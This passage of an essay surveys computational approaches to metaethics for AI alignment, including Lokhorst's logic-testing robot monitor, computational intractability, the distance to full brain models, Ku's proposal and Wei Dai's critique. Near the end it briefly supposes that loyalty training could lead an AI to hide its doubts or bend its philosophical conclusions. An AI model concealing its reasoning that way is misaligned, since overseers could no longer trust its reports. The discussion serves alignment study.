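Lokhorst's *Computational Meta-Ethics* (2011) had already described a program that does a kind of metaethics, and parts of it run on an ordinary computer. Lokhorst imagines a robot that reasons about its duties and can examine the logic it reasons with. The robot has seven logical modules, another module with the principles of obligation that Ernst Mally published in 1926, and one that monitors the rest. The monitor combines Mally's principles with each logic in turn and uses automatic theorem provers to determine what follows.

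The monitor checks for three unwanted consequences and one desirable one. The unwanted ones are that whatever happens is obligatory, that whatever is obligatory happens, and that a duty to do one of two things implies a duty to do a particular one. A nurse who must call a patient's wife or son, for instance, may be free to choose which. The desirable consequence is that if something is obligatory, its opposite isn't.

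| Logic | Whatever happens is obligatory | Whatever is obligatory happens | A duty to do A or B is a duty to do A or a duty to do B | No duty has an opposite duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| Łukasiewicz | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| Intuitionistic | follows | – | – | follows |
| R | – | – | – | – |
| RM | – | – | follows | – |
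| RM3 | – | follows | follows | follows |
| KR | – | – | – | follows |

Only KR, one of a family of "relevant" logics that require a real connection between premises and conclusion, passes all four tests. The computer took several hours to prove that Łukasiewicz's logic has the first two unwanted consequences, and the proofs are about a hundred lines long. One of the other results still required some human ingenuity.

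KR is also undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine in every case whether a formula follows from it. The monitor could wait forever for an answer. This didn't happen with these four formulas, but Lokhorst says it would be fatal for a robot on a battlefield or in a hospital.

The monitor can't evaluate its own criteria, which Lokhorst took from Mally and his commentators. He suggests that future versions might also reject any logic that derives obligations from purely factual premises. Of the seven logics, only R avoids this, and R has already failed the test about opposite duties, so the extra criterion would leave the robot with no acceptable logic. Similarly, Ku's program can find the reading of Leo's brain that best satisfies its criteria but can't determine whether those criteria are right.

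In a forum thread, *Lokhorst computational metaethics 2011*, a reader complained that Lokhorst's paper puts all our confusion about obligation into a symbol and then moves the symbol around. Another replied that Lokhorst makes no metaethical claims and only shows how one might implement metaethics in a machine. Both comments seem fair. Ku, by contrast, tries to say what obligation consists of, in terms of a person's standards and the brain states that carry them, which is a large part of why her program needs too much computation to run. Lokhorst calls his design a "proof of concept" and lists the amount of computation moral reasoning requires among the subjects needing further work.

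### The cost of approximate answers

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Jakob Stenseke analyses problems from consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based ethics. He finds that most of them are intractable in one way or another, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast as the problems get larger.

For example, suppose someone wants to fund the best combination of 60 aid projects, and the value of each project depends on which others go ahead. There are 2^60 combinations. A computer that checked a billion every second would take about 37 years, and with 70 projects it would take more than 37,000. Shortcuts exist if the projects interact in simple ways, but not in general.

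Ku expects a real AI to use heuristics, but approximation can be hard too. Belief networks are close relatives of Ku's causal models. Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence in such a network is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Stenseke cites a 1998 proof by Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi that even finding an explanation within a fixed factor of the best is NP-hard.

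These results cover the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier. A human brain also has to apply its own standards within a lifetime, so those standards can't require impossible amounts of thought. Simulating one continuation of Ana may take no more computation than simulating one brain for as long as she lives. Most of the computation goes into comparing every possible continuation and every possible reading. An AI could examine a sample of continuations instead, but it would need a reason to think the sample was representative.

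### How far off the brain models are

The program's other requirement, a causal model of every adult brain, is also far out of reach. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but there is still no generally accepted simulation that reproduces all of its behavior.

Mapping has improved greatly since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

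When researchers mapped roughly one cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 million petabytes, and Ku's program requires a model of every adult in the world. The mapping method also involves cutting preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, so nobody could use it on a living person.

Even a complete wiring diagram wouldn't give Ku enough information to work out how a brain would respond to any input. That also depends on the strength of each connection, the chemicals that change how neurons behave, and the way connections change as a person learns. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, therefore treats recording activity, mapping structure and building simulations as separate problems. A model that left out learning might predict what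 Ana will do in the next second, but it couldn't predict what she would value after years of reflection.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) had partial success with the fly. They built a simple simulation from its brain's wiring diagram and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and are needed to start feeding. That is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as the same kind of simple unit, but it is still a long way from simulating how a person would revise their moral views.

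One reader of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* doubted that anyone could yet carry out some of its steps, but thought that even a schema for a friendly AI was very valuable. If an AI used the schema to guess at people's values before good brain models existed, researchers could test its method on small artificial agents whose standards they had designed. Success on those agents would be some evidence that the method would work on humans, but the evidence would be weak if the researchers had built the agents to have the structure described in Ku's theory.

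### Should an AI commit to one theory?

All this assumes that Ku's metaethics is worth approximating. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital money, warned in 2025 against "rolling your own" metaethics. Programmers are similarly told that they can invent new encryption codes but shouldn't protect anything important with one until experts have reviewed it thoroughly and agreed that it is secure. Dai doesn't object to new metaethical ideas, only to people being so confident in their own that they would build a highly consequential system on them.

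Dai's reason is that a design that is safe on one theory may be disastrous on another. He argues that if there are objective moral truths, an AI should find and follow them rather than serve human values. If there are none, an AI that looks for them could be dangerous. And if moral claims only express attitudes, people can't be wrong about their values, so an AI needn't help them reflect. If designers assumed this and were mistaken, people would go without that help. Many philosophers who think moral claims express attitudes would deny that this makes error impossible, but Dai's general point doesn't depend on the example.

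He recommends that designers explain why their scheme would lead to a good or acceptable outcome on every plausible theory. Ku's program does reasonably well on some of them. If moral claims express attitudes, it would still produce the values people would hold after reflecting by their own standards, and most people could probably live with those values. If there are objective moral truths, the program would find them only if people's own standards led to them, for instance because Ana wants to do what is really right and can recognise it.

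The comparison with encryption is limited because a successful attack on a code proves it insecure, whereas philosophers have attacked one another's metaethical theories for over a century without agreeing on which ones failed. If we waited for the kind of consensus Dai wants, we might wait forever. He partly accepts this and recommends, among other things, supporting a pause in AI development.

Dai also suggests working on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how we solve them. A commenter thought it odd to warn people off their own metaethics and then encourage them to try their own metaphilosophy. Dai answered that people have put much less effort into metaphilosophy, so someone might still find an idea that everyone would accept after careful review. Ku believes her theories of meaning and of "ought" already provide the resources to solve metaphilosophy, though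 working out the details would take more effort.

This belief underlies the self-correcting theory she proposed in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. A simple calculation shows what could go wrong. To find a number whose square is 2, we can guess x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat. Starting from 1, we get 1.5, then about 1.417, then about 1.414. Starting from −1, we get the same numbers with a minus sign. The method corrects its errors quickly in both cases, but the starting point determines which answer it reaches.

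An AI that starts with a theory identifying "ought" with a person's standards might similarly correct its account of those standards without questioning the identification. An AI that starts with a theory of objective moral truths might improve that theory just as steadily in another direction. Ku's additional checks, such as having the AI show its work, could catch this only if the people checking had some independent idea of which answer was right. So the "adequate" theory that Ku wants the AI to start with must be more than improvable, and she doesn't say how we would recognise one.

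One forum contributor argues that we need only an AI that does what its user intends. Suppose the user tells it to maximize ethical goodness. If asked right afterwards, the user would say that "ethical goodness" might include things they hadn't thought of, but that it didn't include special favours for their friends and wouldn't change its meaning if power corrupted them. The AI would respect all of this as part of what the user intended. The contributor concludes that we don't need to solve metaethics first, because an AI at least as good at it as we are can do the thinking for us.

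The contributor sees several remaining dangers. The user might be malicious or hold slightly different ethical views from ours. Weaker AIs might also have manipulated people so badly by then that the user sincerely gives a terrible command. In the contributor's example, an advertising campaign is so persuasive that anyone in charge would ask for a universe full of Coca-Cola.

This approach needs an account of what makes something a person's intention, though not a theory of what "ought" means. The AI has to attribute beliefs and desires to the user, which is the problem Ku's earlier stages try to solve. The contributor can reasonably reply that GPT-4 could already work out what people mean in most ordinary cases. That is encouraging for a request to end poverty, but less so for intentions about questions the user has never considered.

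Ku would also object to relying on a single user. In the 2021 discussion, she pointed out that even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that later generations find glaring. She doesn't want to hope the next person we choose is an exception, and she thinks aligning a superintelligence requires "superhuman performance on ethics". The contributor could reply that the user's intention already includes correcting those flaws. Whether it does depends on the user's standards, so the two sides may disagree more about whose standards should set the goal than about the goal itself.

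Dai sees a further problem with both proposals. If metaethics is unsolved, an AI that is good at philosophy should be uncertain whether it ought to serve human intentions at all. Training that rewards complete loyalty might then damage its philosophical reasoning. The AI might conclude that there are no moral truths simply because that view conflicts least with its instructions, or it might learn to hide its doubts. We would then be relying on it for our metaethics after training had given it a reason to prefer certain answers.

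A commenter replied that one system needn't do everything. Some AIs could do philosophical research without applying the results to themselves, others could plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others could be simple tools that follow instructions. Nobody knows whether developers could keep these abilities separate in very capable systems. If they could, the research systems could examine Ku's specification and its rivals, look for cases where it fails, and report to people before anyone used it as a goal.
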